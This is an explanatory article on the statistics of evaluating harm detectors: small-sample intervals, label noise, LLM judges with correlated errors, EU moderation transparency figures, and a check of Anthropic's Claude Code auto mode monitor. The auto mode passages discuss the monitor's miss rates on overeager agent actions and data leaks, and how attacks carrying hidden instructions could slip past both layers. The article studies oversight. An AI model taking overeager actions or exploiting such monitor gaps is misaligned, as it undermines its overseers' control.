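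A small category can make macro averages noisy. One more weapons hit raises macro recall by 3.3 percentage points, while one more harassment hit raises it by only 0.03. Weapons therefore accounts for about 90% of the sampling variance in macro recall. The standard error is 4.4 points for macro recall and about one point for micro recall.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, which presumably means nine. For 9 out of 52, the same formula gives a Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic data leaks, of which auto mode missed 5.7%, the interval is only 4.4% to 7.3%. Anthropic may have averaged over several runs, but repeating the same 52 actions would not make the sample of actions larger.

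### When the count is zero

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. In its default setting, the system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, and Fokou reports a false positive rate of 0%. A system that wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate actions would also block none of 50 more than a third of the time.

The rule of three, which limits the number of misses when a sample contains none, also limits the false positive rate here. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

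p ≈ 3/n.

After zero false positives in 50 actions, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 6%. With Wilson and exact intervals it is about 7%, because they allow a 2.5% chance of error at the upper limit instead of 5%. After zero false positives in 10,000 actions, the Wilson limit would be 0.04%. A vendor could advertise "0% false positives" after either test, but the smaller test can't rule out a rate almost 18 times the 0.4% that Anthropic reports for auto mode.

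Fokou's result could also change if the same 50 actions were run again. In a stricter setting, the system blocked 18 of them, including four blocked by a language model that handles such commands the same way in both settings. Fokou attributes these four blocks to variation in the model's answers between runs, so the default setting might have blocked some of those actions in another run. Fokou had also revised the system's policy after earlier tests exposed gaps, and none of these formulas accounts for such tuning.

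### Related items and the grouped bootstrap

Wilson and exact intervals assume the items are independent. Suppose the 100 self-harm conversations came from 20 users with five conversations each, and the detector caught all five from 16 users and none from the other four. Recall is still 80%, but the evaluator has only 20 independent results. The Wilson interval for 16 out of 20 is 58% to 92%, about twice as wide as the interval for 80 out of 100.

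Usually the items in a group are similar but don't all have the same result. If each group has m items, and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, then n items are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 100 conversations would be worth about 33.

Evaluators rarely know ρ, and real groups differ in size. A grouped bootstrap handles both problems by repeatedly resampling whole groups from the test set with replacement.

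1. Put related items in the same group, for example all conversations from one user or all variants of one attack.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. A group drawn twice counts twice, with all its items.
3. Recalculate the metric.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the 20 users, this gives a recall of 60% to 95%. Redrawing individual conversations would give 72% to 88%, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, a blocked agent often tried again, so the evaluator would group the actions by request and redraw the 128 requests rather than the 253 actions.

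Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how the wrong unit of analysis can change a conclusion. Five language models, each with two prompts, judged which response was better in sets of 100 pairs, giving ten votes per pair and 1,000 per set. One statistical test treated each vote as a separate observation, and another used one result per pair. For one type of question, in 28% of the sets, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not.

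Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies the same principle to comparisons. If two systems judged the same items, the evaluator should resample the items and keep both systems' results for each item together.

The bootstrap doesn't work for very small counts. Redrawing two correct weapons flags always produces two correct flags, so the interval is again 100% to 100%. The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are only a few groups, such as the six or so episodes behind the 29 violations in *Emergence World*'s Claude town.

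### How many harmful items a category needs

The width of recall's confidence interval depends mainly on how many harmful items the test contains, regardless of the number of harmless ones. The table uses Wilson intervals, which assume that the items are independent.

| Harmful items in the category | Interval if the detector catches 80% | Lower limit if it catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 72% |
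| 30 | 63% to 90% | 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 96% |
| 250 | 75% to 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 99.6% |

With fewer than about 30 harmful items, it's better to publish the count ("2 of 10") than a percentage that looks more exact than it is. With 100, recall is worth publishing with its confidence interval. Ranking detectors takes more harmful items. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 90% recall requires about 200 per detector, if each detector is tested on different items.

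These are rules of thumb, and a small count can be enough for some decisions. The upper limit for weapons recall is about 51%, so ten cases are enough to show that nobody should rely on this detector to catch most weapons conversations, but too few to show whether it catches one in ten or four in ten. The evaluator would need a million conversations to collect 100 cases from ordinary traffic, where one conversation in 10,000 is about weapons. Planting cases or taking a stratified sample of unflagged conversations would take less work.

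### A labeler who is right 99.9% of the time

More items don't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a labeler recognizes every harmful conversation in the worked example but also marks a random 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful in each category.

| Category | Real cases | False cases added | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1,000 | 99 | 90% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 100 | 80% | 40% |
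| Weapons | 10 | 100 | 20% | 2% |

The detector flags almost none of the conversations wrongly labeled as positive, so nearly all of them count as misses, and macro recall falls from 63% to 41%. Precision hardly changes because the labeler's random errors rarely fall on the few conversations the detector flagged.

A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. For weapons, the labels now show 2 hits out of 110, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 6.4%. This interval is much narrower than the one for 2 out of 10, and it excludes the true recall of 20%.

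False cases are easy to find when harm is rare. A second reviewer can reread the 110 conversations marked as weapons and remove the 100 wrong labels. Real cases that the labeler overlooked are harder to find, since they could be anywhere among the other 99,890 conversations. If the labeler overlooks cases at random, this mostly leaves fewer cases to measure recall on, but if the labeler overlooks the same cases as the detector, measured recall is too high.

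### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the labeler's error rates can correct the estimated prevalence without rereading anything. Let q₁ be the labeler's sensitivity, or recall, and q₀ its specificity, the share of harmless items that it marks as harmless. If the true prevalence is π, the labeler marks a share

p = q₁π + (1 − q₀)(1 − π)

of all items as harmful. Solving for π gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

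π = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the same calculation that recovers prevalence from a detector's flag rate, with the labeler in place of the detector. For weapons, p is 0.110%, q₀ is 99.9% and q₁ is 100%, so the correction gives the right answer, 0.01%, or ten conversations.

The correction works here only because the labeler made exactly the expected number of false marks. By chance, that number would typically be about ten higher or lower, which would change the corrected count from ten cases to 20 or zero. The evaluator also has to estimate q₀. If experts check the labeler on 5,000 harmless conversations, they should find about five false marks, but could easily find three or seven. With three, the corrected count would be 50 weapons conversations, and with seven it would be −30. Rereading the 110 marked conversations takes less work and is more accurate.

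The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is the labeler's informedness. For a poor labeler it is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies every error in p and q₀. Fiedler recommends reporting informedness as a warning sign. But when harm is rare, the correction can be useless even if informedness is high, as it is for the weapons labeler, at 0.999.

The formula corrects only prevalence. To correct recall, the evaluator can apply it separately to the flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate the numbers of correct flags and misses. This assumes that the labeler makes errors at the same rates in both groups.

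### Correcting rates scored by a language model

Many evaluators now label items with a language model, often called an LLM judge, and report its counts as if they were true. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overstates rare outcomes and understates common ones. For example, if 1% of items are harmful, a judge that flags 90% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones will give a rate of 1.9%.

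Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen formula and give an interval that accounts for chance variation in both the test set and the human-labeled calibration set used to estimate the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judge scores almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

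However, people could have used those 200 labels to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. For all seven judges they tested, human labels alone gave a steadier estimate than the same number of human labels combined with the judge. By their condition, when harm is rare, using the judge can do better only if its false positive rate is roughly lower than the prevalence. A judge that wrongly marks 0.1% of conversations can't meet this condition for a harm that occurs in 0.01% of them.

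Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address a slightly different problem, which is how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a set limit α. If the judge has recall r and false positive rate f, a true failure rate of α corresponds to a judged rate of

f + (r − f)α.

The judged rate has to be below this by a margin that reflects the uncertainty in r, f and the judged rate.

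Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of a chatbot's responses are harmful. A judge with r = 90% and f = 2% scores 10,000 responses, and people label another 1,000, of which 50 are harmful. At a true rate of 5%, the judge would mark 6.4% of responses as harmful. With the margin, the chatbot passes only if the judge marks fewer than 5.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 4.0%. An ordinary test using only the 1,000 human labels would require a rate below about 3.9%, so the 10,000 judged responses add very little here.

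#### When the judge's error rates change

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the test set and the calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution by also assuming that the two sets are independent. The true rate of harmful items can differ between the sets, as Lee and colleagues stress, so an evaluator can calibrate on a set that contains extra harmful items.

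But a judge's error rates often change. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which introduces a Chinese safety benchmark, cites an audit that checked safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found they got substantially worse when the kind of material changed and the meaning was ambiguous. It also cites work in which changing only the judge's prompt changed the reported rate of harmful responses.

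Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared calibration can distort a comparison more than leaving them uncorrected. Two judges graded two language models' answers to biology questions. The better model was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than the other model's. The uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind according to one judge and 11.5 according to the other. The shared calibration widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points, with 95% intervals entirely below zero.

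PPI++ did better. It starts with the rate that people found in a small sample of one model's answers, then adjusts that rate based on the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology comparison, PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, PPI++ needs a sample with the same true rate as the test set, so a calibration set with extra harmful items would bias the estimate.

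### When the detector and the judge make the same mistakes

Suppose an LLM judge labels harassment in the worked example. It misses 60 of the 1,000 harassing conversations and wrongly marks 150 of the 99,000 harmless ones as harassment. Its errors could be unrelated to the detector's, or all 60 could be among the 100 cases the detector missed and all 150 among the detector's 300 false alarms.

| Judge's errors | Flags counted as correct | Measured precision | Measured recall |
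|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 75% | 90% |
| Unrelated to the detector's | 846 | 71% | 78% |
| Shared with the detector | 1,050 | 88% | 96% |

The judge is right on 99.8% of conversations in both of the last two rows, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether the detector will look worse or better than it is. When the judge makes the same errors as the detector, the detector's false alarms are counted as correct flags and its misses aren't counted at all.

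The Rogan-Gladen correction can't fix this if it uses the judge's overall error rates. Applied separately to flagged and unflagged conversations, it estimates 1,117 correct flags and −117 misses, which gives a recall of 112%. An evaluator would notice that this is impossible, but milder overlap would produce a wrong number that looks believable. Evaluators can avoid the problem by having people label samples from both groups and estimating the judge's error rates separately in each.

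#### Shared model families

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. A judge could underrate a detector more accurate than itself in the same way.

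Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general data set and 0.60 on a safety data set. For three of Google's Gemini models, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.32 on the same two data sets. The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07 on the general data set), but the small models were also much less accurate. These judges chose the better of two responses, so the correlations may differ for judges that label rule violations.

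For the same reason, adding judges helps less than it seems to. By the formula for grouped items, the ten judges in Hossain and colleagues' main panel (five models with two prompts each) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An evaluator who accepted every unanimous label would have accepted those 51 errors.

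Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to judge the decisions of auto mode's classifier, which Anthropic says runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If both models had made the same errors, auto mode would have looked better, so shared errors can't explain its 81% miss rate. The judge also had a list of permitted targets, fixed in advance, which left less room for both models to misread a case in the same way. A human check of 50 judgements found 44 agreements, which still leaves some doubt about the judge because the Wilson interval for the agreement rate is 76% to 94%.

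#### Shared policy texts

Two models can also make the same mistake because they are given the same rules. If a harassment policy doesn't mention veiled threats, a detector and a judge that both follow it literally will miss them. The evaluator then measures how consistently the two models apply the policy, but not how much harassment the policy leaves out.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of general language models overlap with those of specialized decision models, including Jev, which Beno also tested. The general models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when told to pay attention to scope and negation. The paper lists possible causes, including literal reading, unstated conventions in the rubric, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them. Beno's two labeling models agreed on 99.9%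 of labels, and some of that agreement could likewise come from a shared misreading of the rules.

Papers sometimes also use a detector's policy text as evidence that a benchmark's labels are wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a detector that bases its decisions on written policies, and lists benchmark items labeled "safe" that the detector flagged. One recommends cinnamon and raw eggs to regulate blood sugar. The detector flagged it under a rule against false information that may harm the public, and the paper treats the "safe" label as an error.

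The paper may well be right about that item, but reviewing only the disagreements introduces a bias. Suppose reviewers accept the harassment detector's reasoning on 100 of its 300 false alarms and change those labels to "harmful". The detector's measured precision rises from 75% to 83%. If 100 of the 900 flags counted as correct were also mislabeled, its true precision would still be 75%, but nobody would have checked those flags. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the detector and the label agree, without seeing either decision.

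## Checking published accuracy claims and writing a checkable report

Outsiders can't relabel a company's data or redraw its samples. They usually have one percentage and a sentence describing it, or at best three or four percentages. Simple arithmetic on these can still show what the company counted, and sometimes that its figures can't all come from the same data.

### Meta's wrongful removals and its proactive rate

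Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for the precision of its moderation on Facebook and Instagram. According to Particle.news' summary, *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta removed less than 0.1% of all content in error. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to one in ten Facebook removals was wrong. These error rates differ because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of removals.

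The first percentage divides wrongful removals by everything people posted, so it measures how often Facebook takes down harmless posts. The second divides them by all removals, which helps in deciding how far to trust a removal. Neither percentage depends on how much violating content Meta left up. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook in three months. If these were at most 10% of all removals, Facebook removed at least 365 million items.

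An older figure, Facebook's "proactive rate", caused more confusion. It is the share of the content Facebook acted on that the company found before any user reported it. In 2021 the rate for hate speech was about 97%. The denominator leaves out hate speech that Facebook never acted on, but the figure was easy to misread as the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught. Internal documents disclosed that year by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, replied that removals were the wrong measure and that he preferred prevalence, here the share of content views that go to hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half, to about 0.05%.

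A detector can have a proactive rate of 97% and very low recall. Suppose the harassment detector in the worked example had found 90 of the 1,000 harassing conversations, and users had reported another three. The proactive rate would be 90/93, or 97%, but recall would be 9%. If users then stopped reporting, the proactive rate would rise to 100% without any change in the detector.

Rosen's preferred measure, prevalence, shows what users are exposed to, but it isn't recall either, because it also falls when people post less hate speech. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) includes enforcement precision, but readers can't combine this with prevalence to calculate recall, since precision counts items and prevalence counts views. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools will help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the models that measure prevalence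 resemble the ones that remove content, the prevalence figure will also omit violations that both miss.

### The EU's reporting template

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also break the indicators down by official language. The European Commission's template for these reports, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), has fields for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", with separate rows for each type of moderation system. The largest platforms first had to use this template for the second half of 2025.

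Recall can't be calculated from removed content alone, because that content includes no misses. If the operator in the worked example removed all 1,200 conversations flagged for harassment and scored only those, recall would be 100%, and accuracy would equal precision, at 75%. A platform that followed the wording exactly would report its precision twice, once as accuracy, and a recall of 100% however much it missed.

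The Commission may have wanted figures for the systems that remove content automatically, measured on a wider set of content. Recall would then make sense, but the platform would have to choose that set. It could use a random sample of all posts, everything its moderators looked at or everything anybody removed, and recall could be very different for each. The regulation requires platforms to describe their method. It also suggests further indicators, such as the false positive rate and the false omission rate (the share of unflagged items that are harmful), but it doesn't specify a formula or population for any of them.

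In content moderation, platforms must report how much illegal or prohibited content users see, for example as a share of all views. Readers can use this as a rough estimate of prevalence and compare it with the prevalence implied by a platform's accuracy figures.

The platform's breakdown by language excludes items whose violation lies only in an image, so the language-specific figures don't have to average out to the overall one.

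### Accuracy from appeals and from re-review

The rules don't define accuracy, so a platform can base it on the outcome of appeals. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with re-reviewing a sample of removals. They think the text also allows a description in words, which readers can't test.

Suppose the operator removes all 1,200 conversations flagged for harassment, 300 of them wrongly. Users appeal 100 of the wrongful removals, and the operator reverses 60. If accuracy means the share of removals not overturned on appeal, it is 1,140/1,200, or 95%. Reviewers who reread a random sample of 300 removals would find about 225 correct, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 80%.

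The appeals figure takes almost no work to produce because the records already exist, but it improves when the operator rejects more appeals. If the operator reversed only 20 removals instead of 60, reported accuracy would rise to 98.3% even though there were still 300 mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues show that successful appeals can set a lower limit on wrongful removals, but readers can't use that limit to detect a bad accuracy figure calculated from the same appeals.

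They also note that the DSA requires platforms to disclose what happened, but not to set a target beforehand. A platform that reports 75% precision has therefore not missed any required target.

Readers can't always tell from a measure's label which method a platform used. In a study of Instagram summarised by Agarwal and colleagues, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2026) found names such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" used for measures that aren't equivalent. They compared Instagram's transparency reports with its records of individual decisions, its risk assessment and an independent audit. Their method is to check whether figures agree within a report, with other sources and with earlier periods, and to treat any disagreement as a reason to investigate, since a reporting fault could cause it as easily as bad moderation.

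EU-wide appeal statistics have a similar denominator problem. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, puts this at about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. Because users contest only some decisions, the 30% doesn't measure the share of all moderation decisions that are mistaken.

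The total number of decisions is far larger. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that eight social media platforms filed 630 million decisions in the EU's public database in the second half of 2025. At that rate, these eight alone would file about 2.5 billion in two years, and 50 million reversals would be 2% of that. The true share of mistakes could be higher, since many people don't appeal.

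### Rebuilding the counts behind three percentages

Trujillo and colleagues collected the accuracy, precision and recall that the eight platforms reported under the new template. The platforms didn't report the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, but readers can calculate their proportions if all three ratios come from the same set of decisions.

The first step is to check that the ratios are compatible. False alarms can't be a larger share of all decisions than they are of flags, because flags are only some of the decisions. For the same reason, misses can't be a larger share of all decisions than they are of harmful units. Adding the two gives

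1 − accuracy ≤ (1 − precision) + (1 − recall).

If the ratios pass, the next step is to find the share of decisions that concern harmful units. For each harmful unit, the detector makes on average 1 − r misses, where r is recall. It also raises r(1 − P)/P false alarms, where P is precision. Errors make up 1 − A of all decisions, where A is accuracy, so the harmful share is

π = (1 − A) / [1 − r + r(1 − P)/P].

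LinkedIn reported an accuracy of 99%, a precision of 98% and a recall of 87%. The formula gives a harmful share of 6.8%. Out of 10,000 decisions, 677 would concern violating content. The system would find 589 of these and miss 88. It would also raise 12 false alarms and correctly leave 9,311 items alone.

The table applies this to all the filings, which Trujillo and colleagues reproduce without defining the measures. The last two columns follow from the formula.

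| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1.0% or less | 99.0% or more |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 1.8% or less | 98.2% or more |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% | 93% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 26% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (145%) | none |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 4% |
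| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% | 25% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% | 41% |

Rounding makes some of these results imprecise. LinkedIn's violating share could be anywhere from 3% to 11%, and Pinterest's from 63% to 86%. The 100% accuracy reported for Facebook and Instagram can't be exact, because their precision and recall are below 100%. The table is based on the assumption that it was rounded up from at least 99.5%.

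#### Snapchat's incompatible figures

Snapchat's accuracy figure implies that 16% of decisions were wrong. But 6% of flags were wrong and 5% of violations were missed, so at most 11% of decisions could have been wrong, or 12% allowing for rounding.

Averaging over countries doesn't explain the gap either. Snapchat reported its figures by country, and the overall figures might be averages of those. But the limit holds in each country, so it also holds for the averages, provided that all three use the same weights. So Snapchat's three figures must come from different data, weights or definitions, unless one of them is a mistake.

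Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software validate every report before a platform publishes it. Checking the inequality would take one line of code and would have caught this problem.

#### TikTok's missing true negatives

TikTok's figures pass the check, but they imply almost no true negatives. With no true negatives, accuracy would equal the Jaccard index (the overlap between flags and violations), which is 91.7% given TikTok's precision and recall. TikTok reported an accuracy of 91.8%, so it seems to have scored its system on a set that contained almost no harmless items except false alarms.

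According to a report in Social Media Today, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the same six months, with a precision of 97.6%. Both numbers match the filing, so TikTok may have entered the automated share of its removals as "recall". The only misses would then be violations that human moderators removed later, and violations that nobody found would not count, as with Facebook's proactive rate.

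Readers can test this guess against TikTok's next report, which covers the first half of 2026. Automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals in that period, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). If the report also gives recall as 94.1%, the guess becomes much more likely to be right.

TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but reported 91.8% in its filing for the second half. If both figures measured the same thing, the share of wrong decisions would have risen about tenfold in six months, from 0.8% to 8.2%. A change in definition is more likely, though TikTok hasn't confirmed one, so the two figures are not good evidence of a trend.

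#### YouTube and the detector that never flags

YouTube's accuracy of 98.92% on user content looks excellent next to Snapchat's 84%. But a recall of 0.15% means that the system found about one violation in 670. A system that never flagged anything would have almost exactly the same accuracy. The real system gains only about 14 correct decisions per million. (YouTube filed ranges instead of single values, so these results are approximate.)

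It's hard to believe that YouTube's automated moderation misses 99.85% of violations, so the recall figure may have an unusual definition. Accuracy can't show whether it does, because if violations were this rare, accuracy would be about 98.9% either way.

Facebook's 100% accuracy is similar. The system's recall was 52%, so it missed nearly half of the violating content in the test. Its accuracy can be at most about half a percentage point higher than that of a system that never flags anything.

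#### X's test set

X's figures imply that about three quarters of the items it counted were violations, which can't be true of ordinary posts. The items may have come from a queue of suspicious posts, or X may have built a test set with extra violations.

The difference affects how to interpret X's precision of 99.8%. If X measured it on a set with 75% violations, the formula from the discussion of prevalence gives a false positive rate of 0.59%. In a stream of posts where 1% are violations, the same false positive rate and recall would give a precision of 63%. But if X measured precision on a random sample of its real removals, 99.8% is the right figure for its service, and the three ratios come from different sets. X would have to report which set it used for precision.

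#### Two totals for the same decisions

Calculating the number of wrongful removals from precision requires the total number of actions, which differs between the platforms' official records. LinkedIn's report lists 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the EU's database of individual decisions contains 0.15 million. If LinkedIn's 98% precision applied to all of them, about 80,000 actions would have been wrong based on the report, but only 3,000 based on the database. For YouTube's user content, the report's total is 29.95 million and the database's is 0.17 million.

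Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram both reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. If the database is right, the "automatically removed content" in the template would be an empty set for both platforms.

The language breakdown is also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages and X for seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country. Pinterest didn't break its figures down by language or country. These reports were the first round under the new rules. The European Commission already lists reports from August 2026, so readers can check whether later filings are more consistent.

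### Checking Anthropic's figures for auto mode

AI developers also publish error rates for the detectors that monitor their agents. Anthropic is unusually open about Claude Code's auto mode, giving the size of every test set and identifying the 17% miss rate as the main remaining risk. Readers can still check what the claims cover.

The 17% and the false positive rate of 0.4% apply only to the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode also has a probe that scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, for hidden instructions. Anthropic says an attack is much harder when it has to get past both, but gives no error rate for the probe or for the two combined.

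Multiplying the probe's miss rate by the classifier's gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. Suppose the probe missed 10% of attacks and the classifier missed 5.7%, its miss rate on synthetic data leaks. If their errors were independent, 0.57% of attacks would get past both. But if the probe also missed every attack that the classifier missed, 5.7% would get through. The classifier can't see the text that the probe scans, which may make shared errors less common, but only a test of both layers on the same attacks would show how often both miss the same attack.

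Anthropic also says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but incorrectly judged that the user had agreed to the action. But 17% of 52 is about nine misses, so if Anthropic examined only this test set, "most" could mean as few as five. Anthropic used the same set to choose the classifier's input, and found that performance got worse when it included the agent's own messages and the output of its tools. With 52 actions, one changed decision moves the miss rate by 1.9 percentage points, so readers would need the counts to judge how strong that result is.

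#### Does the percentage fit the sample size?

A percentage that comes from a simple count, such as the share of actions a detector missed, must match a whole number of items. A reader can check this by multiplying the percentage by the sample size, then dividing the nearest whole numbers on either side of the result by the sample size. At least one of them should give the published percentage after rounding.

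Auto mode's 17% miss rate is consistent with nine misses out of 52, which is 17.3%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives the 6.6% reported for the classifier's first stage, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%.

A failure doesn't mean that the number is wrong, and the same arithmetic can narrow down the explanations.

- **Dropped items.** Anthropic might have left out some of the 52 actions. But no sample smaller than 61 gives 6.6% after correct rounding (4/61 is 6.56%), so this can't be the whole explanation. If somebody cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, three misses in 45 (6.67%) would fit.
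- **Repeated runs.** Anthropic might have run all 52 actions several times and averaged the results. This needs at least seven runs, for example 24 misses in 364 decisions. Five or ten runs wouldn't give 6.6% either.
- **Weights.** If some actions counted more than others, almost any percentage is possible.

Anthropic doesn't say which of these it did, if any. Without the counts, a reader can't calculate a proper confidence interval for the 6.6%.

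The test works well only when samples are small and percentages are reported precisely. With 52 items, only 53 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0% to 100.0% are possible, so a wrong number picked at random would fail about 95% of the time. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, about half of wrong numbers pass. With 1,000 items, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so Anthropic's 1.8% and 5.7% for synthetic leaks could not fail.

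### A one-page report

Readers wouldn't have to reconstruct anything if evaluators published the counts and said where they came from. This page gives both for the worked example, which is entirely invented, including the detector's version, its threshold and the labeling procedure.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | version 2.1; flags at a score of 0.60 or higher; threshold chosen on other data |
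| Unit | one conversation judged against one category |
| Eligible population | all 100,000 conversations in the test, 3 categories, 300,000 decisions |
| Selection | ordinary traffic, nothing planted or removed |
| Reference labels | people labeled every conversation without seeing the detector's decisions |
| Label quality | a second person reread every conversation labeled harmful and a random sample of the rest |
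| No verdict | 0 timeouts, 0 unclear labels |
| Exclusions | none |
| Intervals | 95% Wilson, treating conversations as independent |
| Micro average | precision 75.4%, recall 88.5%, F1 0.814 |
| Macro average | precision 85.0%, recall 63.3%, mean of the F1s 0.651 |
| Averaging rule | the three harm categories only, without a "safe" class; a category scoring 0/0 would be left out and named |
| Decision accuracy | 99.85% (never flagging: 99.63%) |

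| | Harassment | Self-harm | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 900 | 80 | 2 |
| False positives | 300 | 20 | 0 |
| False negatives | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| True negatives | 98,700 | 99,880 | 99,990 |
| Prevalence | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| Precision | 75% (72% to 77%) | 80% (71% to 87%) | 2 of 2 (34% to 100%) |
| Recall | 90% (88% to 92%) | 80% (71% to 87%) | 2 of 10 (6% to 51%) |
| False positive rate | 0.30% | 0.02% | 0 of 99,990 |

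The second table is the essential part, because readers can calculate every ratio in it from the four counts. The ratios are included for convenience and to help catch typing errors. If an evaluator has room for only one line per category, the counts should take priority over the ratios.

The page should also list what the evaluator didn't count. Most operators don't label all their traffic, and they can say so without weakening the rest of the report. The entries for harassment would depend on how much the reviewers labeled. The middle column uses the random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations, which contained two cases.

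| Harassment | Everything labeled | Flags and 2,000 random others | Flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| False positives | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| False negatives | 100 | about 99 (12 to 357) | not counted |
| True negatives | 98,700 | about 98,701 (98,443 to 98,788) | not counted |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% (72% to 99%) | not measured |
| False alarms per 1,000 conversations | 3 | 3 | 3 |

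"Not counted" is better than an empty cell or a zero. Readers may take an empty cell for an oversight, and software may turn it into a zero. A zero for false negatives would give a recall of 100%.

If several conversations come from the same user, the evaluator should also state the number of users and calculate the intervals by resampling users. If a language model supplied the labels, the evaluator should report the model's name, its instructions and its error rates among both flagged and unflagged conversations.

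#### How this compares with existing guidance

The EU template has fields for three ratios per system and up to 5,000 characters of text to explain them. Replacing the ratios with four counts would add only one number and let readers calculate every indicator the European Commission suggests. Readers would still need to know the unit and the population, which currently appear only if a platform describes them in the text.

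Agarwal and colleagues list eight items that would make a platform's report checkable. Like the page above, their list includes the population and the source of each figure. It also includes a target, the date the platform set it, the number of decisions users could appeal and the number reversed. An operator who has promised a certain precision or recall should add these, because the page above describes performance but doesn't show whether the operator kept the promise. Agarwal and colleagues also want the model and policy versions at both the original decision and the appeal, so that readers can tell whether a reversal corrected a mistake or followed a rule change.

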